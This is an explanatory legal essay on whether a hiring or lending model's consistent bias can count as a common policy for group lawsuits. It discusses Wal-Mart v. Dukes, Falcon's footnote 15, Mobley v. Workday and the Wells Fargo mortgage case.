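# When a model's consistent disposition counts as one common policy in law

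## Group lawsuits, common policies and decisions made by models

A group lawsuit joins many people's claims against one defendant in a single case. Courts in the United States allow it only if the claims have something in common. When the claims arise from thousands of separate decisions, the common element is usually a policy, meaning a rule, practice or procedure that the defendant applied to everyone in the group. A court can then judge once, for all of them, whether the policy was lawful. AI models now make or shape many such decisions. A model may contain no rule about age or sex and still quite regularly treat some people worse, and courts have barely begun to decide whether that regularity counts as a common policy.

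Suppose a large employer has a model grade a million job applications from A to D. Recruiters read the As and Bs and rarely get to the rest. Some older applicants suspect that the model marks them down, perhaps because of an early graduation year or a long work history. One applicant can do very little about this alone. She doesn't know her grade, other people's grades, or whether someone better took the job, and an expert who can analyze the grading system may cost more than her claim is worth. As a group, the applicants could demand everyone's grades, share the cost of one expert and offer a lawyer a case worth taking. The employer would then face one very large claim instead of separate small ones, most of which nobody would have brought.

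### Suing as a group

Group lawsuits are usually class actions. One or a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in a defined group, and the judgment generally binds the absent members too, whether the class wins or loses. Before a judgment can bind them, a judge must certify the class, which means allowing the case to proceed on the group's behalf.

In a collective action, by contrast, people become members only by joining in writing. Congress chose this form for federal wage and age-discrimination claims, so the older applicants would use it for their federal claim. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending California case about hiring software, have done the same. Members must be "similarly situated", but Congress did not define the phrase, and federal appeals courts disagree about its meaning.

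Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions. Rule 23(a) requires that the class be too large for everyone to join as a named party, that its members share "questions of law or fact", that the named plaintiffs' claims be typical of the rest, and that those plaintiffs adequately protect the absent members' interests. The existence of a policy matters most to the second requirement, Rule 23(a)(2), which is called commonality.

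In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court majority held that commonality requires claims to rest on a shared contention whose truth or falsity would settle an issue central to every claim "in one stroke". The majority rejected a literal reading, under which almost any shared question would be enough, such as "Did we all apply to the same company?" For the applicants, "Does the model lower a grade because the applicant is older?" might qualify, but "Did this employer treat me unfairly?" would not, because the answer for one person can't be inferred from the answer for another.

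A class that passes Rule 23(a) must also fit one of the types in Rule 23(b). Rule 23(b)(2) covers cases in which a single court order would help every member at once, such as an order to stop using the grades or to fix the model. Members of such a class have no right to leave it, and the court need not notify them. Claims for individual sums of money, such as lost wages, belong under Rule 23(b)(3). Members then get notice and may opt out, and the plaintiffs must also show that the common questions outweigh the individual ones (predominance) and that a class action is better than the other ways of deciding the dispute. Whether the model marks older people down may be a question common to all the applicants, but whether a particular woman was qualified and would have got the job with a better grade is an individual one. So the same evidence about a model could be enough for an order to change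 it but not for back pay.

### Disparate impact, and who still enforces it

The applicants would probably claim disparate impact rather than accuse the employer of setting out to exclude them. Disparate impact is unlawful discrimination by a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group, and it doesn't require proof of intent. A plaintiff has to show a significant disparity between the group and other people, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

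The employer can then defend the practice. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, it must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Under the age statute, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), that employees but not job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under that statute. In the six states those courts cover, that would end the applicants' federal claim before the court examined the model.

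The specific practice being challenged can be one step in a longer process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used an examination that had a disparate impact on Black candidates for promotion, and argued that its final promotions were balanced. The Supreme Court rejected that defense. By the same reasoning, applicants could challenge a grading model even if recruiters' later choices removed the disparity.

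Federal agencies can also bring disparate-impact cases, but they have been withdrawing from this work since April 2025. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, told agencies to give such enforcement low priority. By August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had ended its disparate-impact enforcement, in line with other agencies, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII, so private plaintiffs can still sue under it. They can also sue under the age statute where the courts allow it. States have their own rules too, and lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new one, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

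The law on lending is less settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in credit, and Regulation B, which implements it, had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The Bureau had never before held that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) by the law firm Husch Blackwell. It adopted the rule after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

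Borrowers can still argue that the Act itself forbids lending practices with discriminatory effects, whatever the regulation now provides. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the Bureau's reading, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such suit.

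All this leaves more of the work to private plaintiffs, and they have to get past *Dukes*.

### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Three current and former Wal-Mart workers asked to represent some 1.5 million women in a sex discrimination suit against the company, which had about 3,400 stores and more than a million employees. They objected to the discretion store managers had over pay and promotion. Managers set hourly pay within a two-dollar band, with no criteria for where in the band a worker should fall, and chose people for entry-level management jobs by what the trial court called a "tap on the shoulder". Women held 70% of the hourly jobs and 33% of the management ones. The plaintiffs could point to no written rule against promoting women, and the company forbade sex discrimination and penalized managers for it. They argued that a strong, uniform company culture biased each manager's choices, perhaps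 without the manager noticing.

The trial court certified the class, and a divided appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, splitting five to four on commonality. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the women wanted to sue over "literally millions of employment decisions at once". He reasoned that without "some glue holding the alleged reasons for all those decisions together", a trial could not give all of them the same answer to the question "why was I disfavored".

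The plaintiffs offered three kinds of evidence to tie the employment decisions together, and the majority accepted none of it. William Bielby, a sociologist, had studied Wal-Mart's culture and personnel practices and concluded that they left the company "vulnerable" to gender bias. At his deposition he conceded that he could not calculate whether 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions reflected stereotyped thinking. The majority considered that question essential and thought his testimony added nothing without an answer to it. Bielby had identified a risk of bias, but the plaintiffs needed to show how often it affected decisions. Nearly all the women would have shared a cause of their treatment if the figure were 95%, but hardly any would have if it were 0.5%.

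The majority also found the statistics insufficient. A regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, had found gaps between men and women in every region. The majority answered that a handful of bad stores could produce a regional gap. Even a gap in all 3,400 stores would not have been enough, it reasoned, because nearly every manager would claim to have used his own sex-neutral standard, and the effects of these standards would differ from store to store. The plaintiffs had also filed about 120 personal accounts, or one for every 12,500 class members, but these concerned only 235 stores.

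The plaintiffs' remaining evidence proved that Wal-Mart left pay and promotion to local managers, but the majority called this "a policy against having uniform employment practices". Discretion can be the basis of a disparate-impact claim, but employees under a discretionary system don't necessarily all have the same claim, because showing that one manager abused his discretion doesn't show that another did. The majority found it "quite unbelievable" that all the managers in a company of that size would use their discretion in a common way without some common direction.

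Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, thought the delegation of discretion was the common policy. It applied in every store, and earlier cases had treated unchecked discretion as a practice that workers could challenge. She argued that one common question is enough for Rule 23(a)(2), and that the majority had focused on differences between class members that belong under predominance. She also disputed the majority's account of the statistics, pointing out that the regression had controlled for the store in which each person worked, job performance and length of service. The majority agreed that a single common question would be enough but did not find one.

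All nine justices agreed that the claims for back pay could not go forward under Rule 23(b)(2), and they rejected a plan to calculate the awards by extrapolating from a sample of cases. They left open whether the women could have met Rule 23(b)(3).

The majority did not believe that thousands of managers, hired separately and working far apart, would lean the same way by accident. That reasoning is about people. A single model that grades every application is different, and the opinion had no occasion to consider one. The majority did say what it would have accepted instead of Bielby's testimony, citing a footnote from 1982.

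### The two routes in footnote 15

Mariano Falcon worked for General Telephone in Irving, Texas. In 1972 the company denied him a promotion to field inspector and promoted several white employees with less seniority. He sued on behalf of the company's Mexican-American employees and the Mexican-Americans it had declined to hire. The trial court certified both groups as a single class without hearing evidence, under a regional precedent that let any victim of race discrimination challenge all of an employer's unequal practices "across the board". After trial, the judge found that General Telephone had discriminated against Falcon only in promotion and against the class only in hiring.

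In *General Telephone Co. of Southwest v. Falcon* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed the class certification. Justice Stevens wrote that there is "a wide gap" between one person's claim of discrimination and the existence of a class of people with the same injury. Footnote 15 gives two ways to bridge it. If an employer had used "a biased testing procedure" on both applicants and employees, a class of everyone the test might have prejudiced "clearly would satisfy" commonality. "Significant proof" of a general policy of discrimination could also "conceivably" justify a class, if the discrimination showed itself in hiring and promotion in the same general fashion, for instance through entirely subjective decisions.

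*Dukes* treated the footnote almost as a test. The majority held the Wal-Mart plaintiffs to the second route and found their proof of a general policy "entirely absent". It wrote that the first route obviously did not apply, since Wal-Mart gave its workers no test and had no "other companywide evaluation method" that anyone could accuse of bias. That phrase is broader than the footnote's wording, and a grading model fits it fairly easily.

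The routes also require different amounts of proof at the start. If everyone sat the same test, whether it is biased is a common question, because a yes would help the whole class and a no would defeat its claim. If the decisions were separate, the plaintiffs need strong evidence of a policy just to show that they have a common question to try. For people who complain about a model, a great deal therefore depends on whether a court treats the model as a single test or as many managers making separate decisions.

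Two things limit the first route. Neither case involved a biased test, so the Court's comments about tests are dicta, meaning that the result did not depend on them. The Court also wrote in the same footnote that Title VII prohibits discriminatory practices, "not an abstract policy of discrimination". Plaintiffs who show that a model has a general tendency still have to connect that tendency to something the employer did to them.

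### What it means for a model to have a disposition

The software that runs a grading model splits each application into short pieces of text called tokens, turns them into numbers and passes the numbers through the model's many layers of multiplication and addition. After training, the coefficients in those layers, called weights, stay the same from one application to the next. A scoring model produces a single number, such as 0.63, and the employer picks a cut-off above which applications go forward. A language model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the grade, or a paragraph explaining the grade, is complete.

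Because of that draw, the same application can get a B on one run and a C on the next. If the model assigns a 60% probability to B and 40% to C, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. An operator can set the software to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the variation. A little can remain because servers process requests in batches, and rounding differences between batches can tip a near tie.

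A disposition is a stable tendency to treat a certain kind of input in a certain way, though it may be a matter of probability and not appear in every case. If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that application *x* gets an A or a B when it lists graduation year *y*, the model has a disposition against older graduates when *p*(*x*, 1985) is lower than *p*(*x*, 2015) for many sorts of applications, run after run. If the two probabilities are 46% and 50%, and 300,000 of the million applicants are older, then about 12,000 fewer of them get an A or a B than would have with the later year. No single file would reveal this, because half of the same applications would have got a C or a D even with the later year.

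A disposition need not involve a motive; a loaded die has a disposition to land on six. A disposition also need not hold in all conditions. A new version of the model, different instructions or a stricter cut-off might shrink the four-point gap or reverse it.

Such a model resembles both the test and the managers that the Court contrasted in *Dukes*. One set of weights grades everybody, as a single test would, but nobody wrote the standard down, and the model may treat identical applications differently on two occasions, as a manager might. Unlike with managers, an expert with access to the model can change the year on ten thousand applications, run them again and count how many results change, which bears on Bielby's concession.

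"Policy" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There it means any function that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Every such system has a policy by definition, however erratic its behavior and whether or not anyone chose it. In that sense, each of Wal-Mart's managers had a policy too, but the women who sued still lost. An engineer's document that calls a grading model "the policy" is therefore not evidence of a common policy under Rule 23, where plaintiffs need a practice that applied to every class member and that a court can judge once for all of them.

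## The view that the deployed model is itself the common policy

The case for treating a model as a common policy starts from *Falcon*'s biased test and doesn't depend on what engineers mean by "policy". An employer need not have written such a test itself. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the decision that established disparate impact, a power company used two commercial aptitude tests. The Supreme Court accepted that the company had not meant to discriminate, but held that it had violated Title VII because its requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate and nobody had shown that they measured ability to do the jobs.

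A deployed model resembles a single test given to every applicant. Any bias in the grades comes from the model, regardless of what the people who read them think. Applicants who challenge a model can show a common policy much more easily than the women in *Dukes* could, because the same software graded them all.

Disparate impact has always been about differences in rates, so it can apply to a model that has only a tendency to disfavor older applicants, such as the four-point gap in the earlier example. Such a model treats many older applicants perfectly well, but a biased test also passes many members of the group it disadvantages. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, 54% of the Black candidates passed the examination, against about 80% of the white candidates.

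A better objection is that a paper test has the same questions for everyone, while hiring software often compares each résumé with a particular job posting. A nurse and a welder are therefore judged by different standards. Defenders of the view can answer that the comparison procedure is the same for both, so if it gives too little credit for skills learned long ago, it may do so for both. But that is a claim about how the software behaves, and it could hold for welding jobs but not for nursing ones.

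Much also depends on what the plaintiffs call the policy. If they mean the model's tendency to mark older people down, they have to prove the tendency to show that there is a policy. If they mean the use of the model on everybody, the defendant will often admit the policy, and the tendency becomes its alleged effect, which a court can leave for trial. The second choice is much better for plaintiffs. Defendants can reply that Wal-Mart also admitted a practice, leaving pay and promotion to local managers, and the women still lost. Plaintiffs then have to answer that a model applies a single standard, while thousands of managers each apply their own. So even this version of the view depends on a fact about the model, that it applies one standard, though this is less to prove than bias.

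### Merrill Lynch's brokers and San Francisco's police

Most employers don't let software hire people unaided, so the view must also account for the humans who act on the grades. The best precedent is *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012), which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided the year after *Dukes*. Some 700 Black brokers challenged two company-wide policies. One let brokers form their own teams, and the other distributed departing brokers' accounts largely according to past success. The plaintiffs argued that brokers tended to pick people like themselves, which kept Black brokers off the good teams and weakened their results, so they also received fewer accounts.

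Local managers had some discretion to veto a team or add criteria for distributing accounts, and Judge Posner conceded that to this extent the case was like *Dukes*. But the managers exercised that discretion within company rules that they could not drop. Posner asked the reader to suppose that some discrimination would have occurred in the branches anyway, and that the two policies increased it. A court could determine the size of the increase for all the brokers together.

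This carries over well to a grading model. Recruiters may be biased themselves, and some will ignore the grades, but one can still ask how much the model adds to what they would have done without it. Judge Posner's ruling was limited, however. The brokers could proceed as a class on whether the policies had an unlawful impact and whether a court should order the company to stop, but working out who had lost money, and how much, might take hundreds of separate trials. Merrill Lynch was also a single employer whose policies everyone knew, so the court did not have to decide whether an unwritten tendency could play the same role, or whether one rule could bind people who worked for different companies.

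*Stockwell v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) concerns weak evidence at the class certification stage. Police officers over forty had passed an examination that put them in line for promotion to assistant inspector. The department abandoned that list and turned to sergeants who had qualified through a different examination. The trial court refused to certify a class, largely because it found fault with the officers' statistics. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed. It reasoned that any flaw in the statistics would affect every officer's claim, so the officers would win or lose together. It left the trial court to consider whether common questions predominated over individual ones.

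Under *Stockwell*, people graded by a model would not have to prove bias before they could sue as a group. But San Francisco had made one identifiable decision about one list. The women in *Dukes* needed statistics to show that a common practice existed, and they could not sue as a class because their statistics were too weak.

### How *Mobley v. Workday* reached certification

A federal trial judge has accepted the model-as-policy argument, at least provisionally. Workday sells hiring software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 without getting any. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not adequately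 allege that Workday was the sort of company the antidiscrimination statutes cover or identify which specific practice caused the disparity.

In July 2024 Judge Lin let the core of an amended complaint go forward. Mobley could not pursue his claims of intentional discrimination, but he could pursue disparate impact, on the theory that Workday acted as the agent of employers who had handed part of their hiring to its software. Given the number of rejections, the variety of the jobs and the timing, she thought it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically for something other than his qualifications. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*.

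This is a small version of the common-policy argument, in which many employers use one screening system and the result is the same each time. It would be weak proof, because the 100 applications also had Mobley in common, and employers could have rejected them all because they disliked his work history for lawful reasons. But at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible.

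### The order of 16 May 2025

In February 2025 Mobley asked to turn his age claim into a nationwide collective action for applicants aged forty and over. Four other applicants who had joined him filed declarations about hundreds of their own rejections. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the request in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

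She found that Mobley had "substantially alleged the existence of a unified policy", which she identified as the use of Workday's AI recommendation system on applicants. She treated the system's effect on older people as the matter to be proved, so each element of disparate impact became a question about the system. In support, she cited *Stockwell* and quoted the sentence about biased tests from *Falcon*'s footnote 15. She did not discuss whether software that compares résumés with job postings differs materially from a test.

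Workday replied that it recommends nobody, so no one could belong to a group of people "denied employment recommendations". Judge Lin pointed to the company's own website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills from a posting and from an application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. A "low", she thought, could count as a recommendation denied. She gave the phrase a definition with three parts:

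1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the person's application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday communicated the result to the employer, or its system rejected the application automatically.

The definition connects every member to the policy. The Supreme Court warned in *Falcon* that Title VII does not prohibit discrimination in the abstract, and under this definition, applying to an employer that uses Workday is not enough to make someone a member. The second part of the definition is rather loose, though, because Judge Lin did not decide whether a rating of "good" or "fair" is a recommendation and told the two sides to work it out.

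Workday also argued that there was no uniform policy, because its customers decide whether to turn on the AI features. The court answered that the definition already excludes applicants whose employers had the features off and those screened only by criteria the employer chose. Judge Lin wrote that Workday would be no different from an Excel spreadsheet if an employer used it only to sort people by age and then refused to interview those above a cut-off.

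This view needs a way to tell the model's policy from its user's, and the spreadsheet comparison provides one, which is to ask where the standard came from. That is easy to answer when the employer sets an age limit, and fairly easy when the software applies an unstated preference that no employer asked for. It's harder when the standard comes from both. Candidate Skills Match, for example, compares applicants with a job posting that the employer wrote. Mobley also alleged that another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector, learned from a company's existing employees whom to favor. (Workday's lawyers said that it only connected employers to other firms' tools, but offered no evidence for this at the time.) Judge Lin thought that common proof could show how far employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, generally caused any disparity. Workday could try later to show that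 its software merely carried out employers' wishes.

Workday argued that if a tool learns from each company's staff, its effect should differ from company to company. Judge Lin was not troubled by this, writing that in nearly every large disparate-impact case, some regions or divisions show a smaller effect than others, or none. She cited *Ellis v. Costco* (2012), a case about sex discrimination in promotion. Costco's expert wanted to analyze each region separately and found no sign of discrimination in some of them. The court preferred the national figures, partly because Costco's promotion practices came from senior management.

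*Ellis* helps plaintiffs only after they have shown a single practice. Costco's top-down system justified adding the regions together, so the total could not also prove that the system was uniform. Plaintiffs who start from the total face the same problem under *Dukes*, because a few bad stores can produce a regional gap. Judge Lin took the steps in the right order, finding a unified policy before turning to the differences, but she based that finding on the plaintiffs' allegations.

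Finally, Workday objected that some applicants had not met the minimum qualifications for every job, some had left signs of their age off their applications, and some had received interviews or offers. The court did not exclude applicants on any of these grounds. Qualification is not an element of a disparate-impact claim, and if mixing qualified and unqualified people distorted the statistics, it would distort them for everyone, which is the same point made in *Stockwell*.

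Judge Lin held that applicants are injured when a biased system scores them and they can no longer compete with other candidates on equal terms, so they need not show that they would have got the job. Defining the injury this way makes it nearly as uniform as the policy, because it happens to everyone at the same step. She acknowledged that this injury supports an order to stop using the system only for people who intend to apply through Workday again, and that someone who wants money may have to show that they were qualified. She suggested that a trial could first settle liability and any such order for the group, then take up damages person by person, much as Judge Posner had divided the Merrill Lynch case.

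### How little the plaintiffs had to show

All of this came at the first of two stages, where the standard is low. The Ninth Circuit has described it as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and the only immediate result of meeting it is a notice inviting other applicants to join. Workday wanted a sliding scale that required plaintiffs to show more as the two sides exchanged more evidence. Judge Lin refused, because defendants could then gain by holding evidence back until after the ruling. Workday had in any case submitted only one declaration, four written answers and some deposition excerpts. Judge Lin was also unmoved by its estimate that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period, because she attributed the group's size to the scale of the alleged discrimination.

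In the second stage, after the parties have gathered the evidence, Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective, and she must then take what the Ninth Circuit calls "a more exacting look". She expressly left Workday free to show at that point that its AI "does not operate in a unified way". The comparison with a test depends on whether it does. The order therefore supports the view on the legal point that, if one system did grade all these people, differences between employers and applicants don't prevent them from suing together. The judge did not decide whether one system did grade them.

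### The case since then

The argument met some difficulty two months later, over two AI features that Workday had acquired when it bought HiredScore in April 2024. Spotlight matches candidates to openings, and Fetch searches current employees and past applicants for people who might suit other openings. Workday wanted applicants graded by these features kept out of the collective, and called HiredScore "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to the trade publication HR Dive. On 29 July 2025 Judge Lin included those applicants. She ruled that HiredScore was part of Workday's platform and that differences between the scoring algorithms were "best addressed at the decertification stage".

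This makes sense as a ruling on who should get a notice, but it fits badly with the biased test. An employer that gives half its applicants one test and half another, written by different people, has two tests, and proof that the first is biased is not evidence that the second is. If the model is the policy, then different models are different policies, unless the plaintiffs can show that they behave alike. The natural remedy is a separate group for each tool, which would keep most of the argument's force and give up only the convenience of a single nationwide group.

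The court approved a notice plan in December 2025, and applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had warned of hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs.

Workday meanwhile tried to get parts of the case dismissed. On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin rejected its argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, as the employment lawyer Heather Bussing explained in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't, so the collective's claim rests on a disputed reading of the statute. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, but Judge Lin refused, according to a July 2026 entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

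The June 2026 ruling has more to do with common policies. In March Judge Lin had dismissed the California-law claims of applicants who lived outside the state, but she allowed them to try again. They then alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening systems from its California headquarters, and that the scores and rejections came from there. In June she let the claims proceed. On Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, the lawyer Adam Brown thought it notable that the judge saw Workday as potentially responsible for its own discriminatory conduct, not merely as a passive software vendor. The applicants and jobs were spread across the country, but on this account one company did the scoring from one place. That is close to what the biased-test argument needs, although the judge was again taking the allegations as true.

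On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs also moved to certify nationwide class actions. They allege that the software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Under Rule 23, the plaintiffs must prove, not just allege, that a common question exists. Workday opposed the motion in November and also moved to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

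Some of the evidence that BIN 1340 describes mainly shows how large the case is. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every thirteen applications, so most applications would fail whether or not AI graded them. Rejections that arrived within hours are better evidence because they suggest that no person read the application carefully, but either Workday's AI or a rule set by the employer could have produced them.

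The plaintiffs also contend that Workday uses information about employers' existing workforces to train its AI to recognize desirable applicants, so that it reproduces any biases that shaped those workforces. Workday denies this. If it is true, the training method would be common to every employer, which would help the plaintiffs. But what the software learned would depend on which workforce it was trained on, and a company with an older staff might end up with a tool that favored older applicants. The plaintiffs would then need to show that most of the workforces had similar biases, or that the software learned from all of them together.

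### Whether a model is easier to examine than a manager

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein gave the view some of its best support in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), although they were not writing about class actions. They argued that people who discriminate may hide their reasons or not know them, and that one can't put the same manager through the same decision again with a different applicant. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine its training data and the outcome it was built to predict. The investigator can also rerun an application with one feature changed, which gets closer to the kind of figure that Bielby could not give.

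Kleinberg and his colleagues attached the condition that someone must keep the records and let investigators see them. That has proved difficult in *Mobley*. Strydom (2026) recounts in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that in May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers, and the court refused because they had not shown that Workday controls the data. In July it refused again because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. In the May 2025 order, however, Judge Lin had noted that the contracts made an exception for court orders, and thought Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify people.

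Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the results may be the most direct evidence of the tool's disposition, but the plaintiffs can't have them. Strydom explains that the court held the testing privileged because the company's lawyers selected the data and used the findings to give legal advice.

The plaintiffs could try to run their own tests by changing the graduation year on invented résumés. They wouldn't need anyone's personal data, only access to Workday's software in the version and with the settings that employers used. Such a test could show whether the tool treats older applicants worse than otherwise identical younger ones. To find out how it treated the people who actually applied, the plaintiffs would still need records that belong to hundreds of employers, and they may have to ask each employer separately.

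## The view that shared software is not a shared decision

Even if the plaintiffs in *Mobley* got every record they want, Workday could still argue that one program can give people the same result for many different reasons, so those people may have nothing else in common. Similarly, one tax code determines everyone's income tax, but people can owe large amounts because of different provisions.

Suppose the grading model gives a C to three older applicants. One lacks a required license. Another sent in an application meant for a different job. The third learned her skills in the 1980s, and the model gives her less credit for them than it would give a recent graduate. The same weights produced all three grades, but only the third had anything to do with age. The applicants share an answer to how they were graded, but *Dukes* requires a common answer to why they were disfavored, and here there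 isn't one.

The argument that shared software is not a shared decision is better than the argument that models are as erratic as Wal-Mart's managers, because it works even if the model is perfectly consistent. People who make it can also accept what the Supreme Court wrote about biased tests in *Falcon*. People who took a biased test have a claim in common because the bias is in the test. Plaintiffs who show only that they all took a test, and that the employer then hired fewer of them, haven't shown that the test was biased, because the test may have been fair and the interviews biased.

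### Wells Fargo's 14,000 rules

The best authority for this view is *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* (2025). Wells Fargo approved 47% of the Black homeowners who applied to refinance their loans in 2020 and 72% of the White ones, according to *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision* (Levitt, Donnan and Choi, 2024). Borrowers sued the bank for "digital redlining", a term that comes from the old practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods. On 5 August 2025, less than three months after Judge Lin's order in *Mobley*, Judge James Donato of the same federal court refused to certify a class.

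The plaintiffs expected the class to have at least 119,100 members. They had first proposed to represent every minority applicant since 2018 whom the bank had refused, charged more or kept waiting longer. By the time of the ruling, they had narrowed their main classes to applicants whom the bank had refused after an automated system approved them. The system might belong to a government agency, to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac (which buy mortgages from lenders), or to Wells Fargo itself. This excluded most of the people with hopeless applications. But someone whom the bank refused after its own score had approved her can't easily blame the score, a problem Judge Donato did not remark on.

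The plaintiffs called the policy they were challenging the "CORE/ECS underwriting system". Wells Fargo replied that no such thing existed and described several separate pieces of software. The plaintiffs did not dispute the details:

- CORE, short for Common Opportunities Results Experiences, guides staff through a loan application. It stores and displays information but makes no lending decisions.
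- The Risk Engine applies tens of thousands of rules, such as a minimum credit score of 700 for one type of loan. Its largest component contains 14,000 rules, draws on more than 1,300 pieces of data and puts each application in a credit risk class.
- The Enhanced Credit Score, or ECS, consists of two scorecards, one for government loans and one for conventional loans. Each fits on two or three sheets of paper, and a person could work out the score by hand.

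After all this, a human underwriter approved or refused the loan. The bank told its underwriters that the Risk Engine never overrides their judgment.

None of this software resembles a language model, and Wells Fargo stated that the scorecards used no AI. The order therefore applies to learned models only by analogy, and the analogy could help either side. A plaintiff could argue that a learned model's single set of weights is a common policy, while a defendant could respond that the model has no list of rules from which the plaintiff could identify the offending rule.

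Amanda Kurzendoerfer, the plaintiffs' expert, compared approval rates using a regression that controlled for the main underwriting factors. She found a statistically significant gap in favor of White applicants, overall and within the proposed classes. Marsha Courchane, the bank's expert, largely accepted the calculation. She testified that such a gap almost always appears on average, and that nobody could tell whether a particular refusal was wrongful without reading at least a sample of the files. Judge Donato declined to exclude the testimony of the plaintiffs' experts, but he found no evidence that the software had caused the gap.

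In housing cases, plaintiffs must prove what the Supreme Court called "robust causality" in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), meaning that the challenged policy, and not some other factor, produced the disparity. The Wells Fargo plaintiffs offered two facts, that every application went through CORE/ECS and that underwriting factors did not explain the gap. Judge Donato held that these facts did not establish a connection between CORE/ECS and the gap. That is hard to dispute, because every application also went through the bank's underwriting department, so the same two facts would equally have shown that the underwriters caused the gap.

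The plaintiffs pointed out that Wells Fargo couldn't explain the gap either, and that it had found three possible proxies for race in the ECS. The judge answered that the burden of proof was theirs. They had also submitted a slide about the 14,000 rules to show how the parts of the system worked together, but he thought it hurt their case. He wrote that complexity does not rule out a class, but that with so many rules the plaintiffs needed "a good explanation" of what the source of discrimination had in common. The underwriters' discretion further weakened their case, because since *Dukes* courts had repeatedly refused to certify classes of borrowers who challenged discretionary loan pricing. He adapted the Supreme Court's question to "why was I denied" and found no common answer.

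### What would have answered "why was I denied"

That question has to be about whether some identifiable cause worked against all the class members, whatever else may have worked against each. If it required a full explanation of every refusal, no large class could ever answer it. Someone who fails a biased test may also have failed to study, yet the Court wrote in *Falcon* that people who took such a test would clearly have commonality. On this reading, the number of rules matters less than it seems to. The plaintiffs' trouble was that they hadn't shown which rule, or group of rules, made things worse for minority applicants.

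Judge Donato did not list the evidence he would have accepted. What he found missing suggests that the plaintiffs needed to show that the software put minority applicants in worse risk classes than it should have, and that a worse class led to more refusals.

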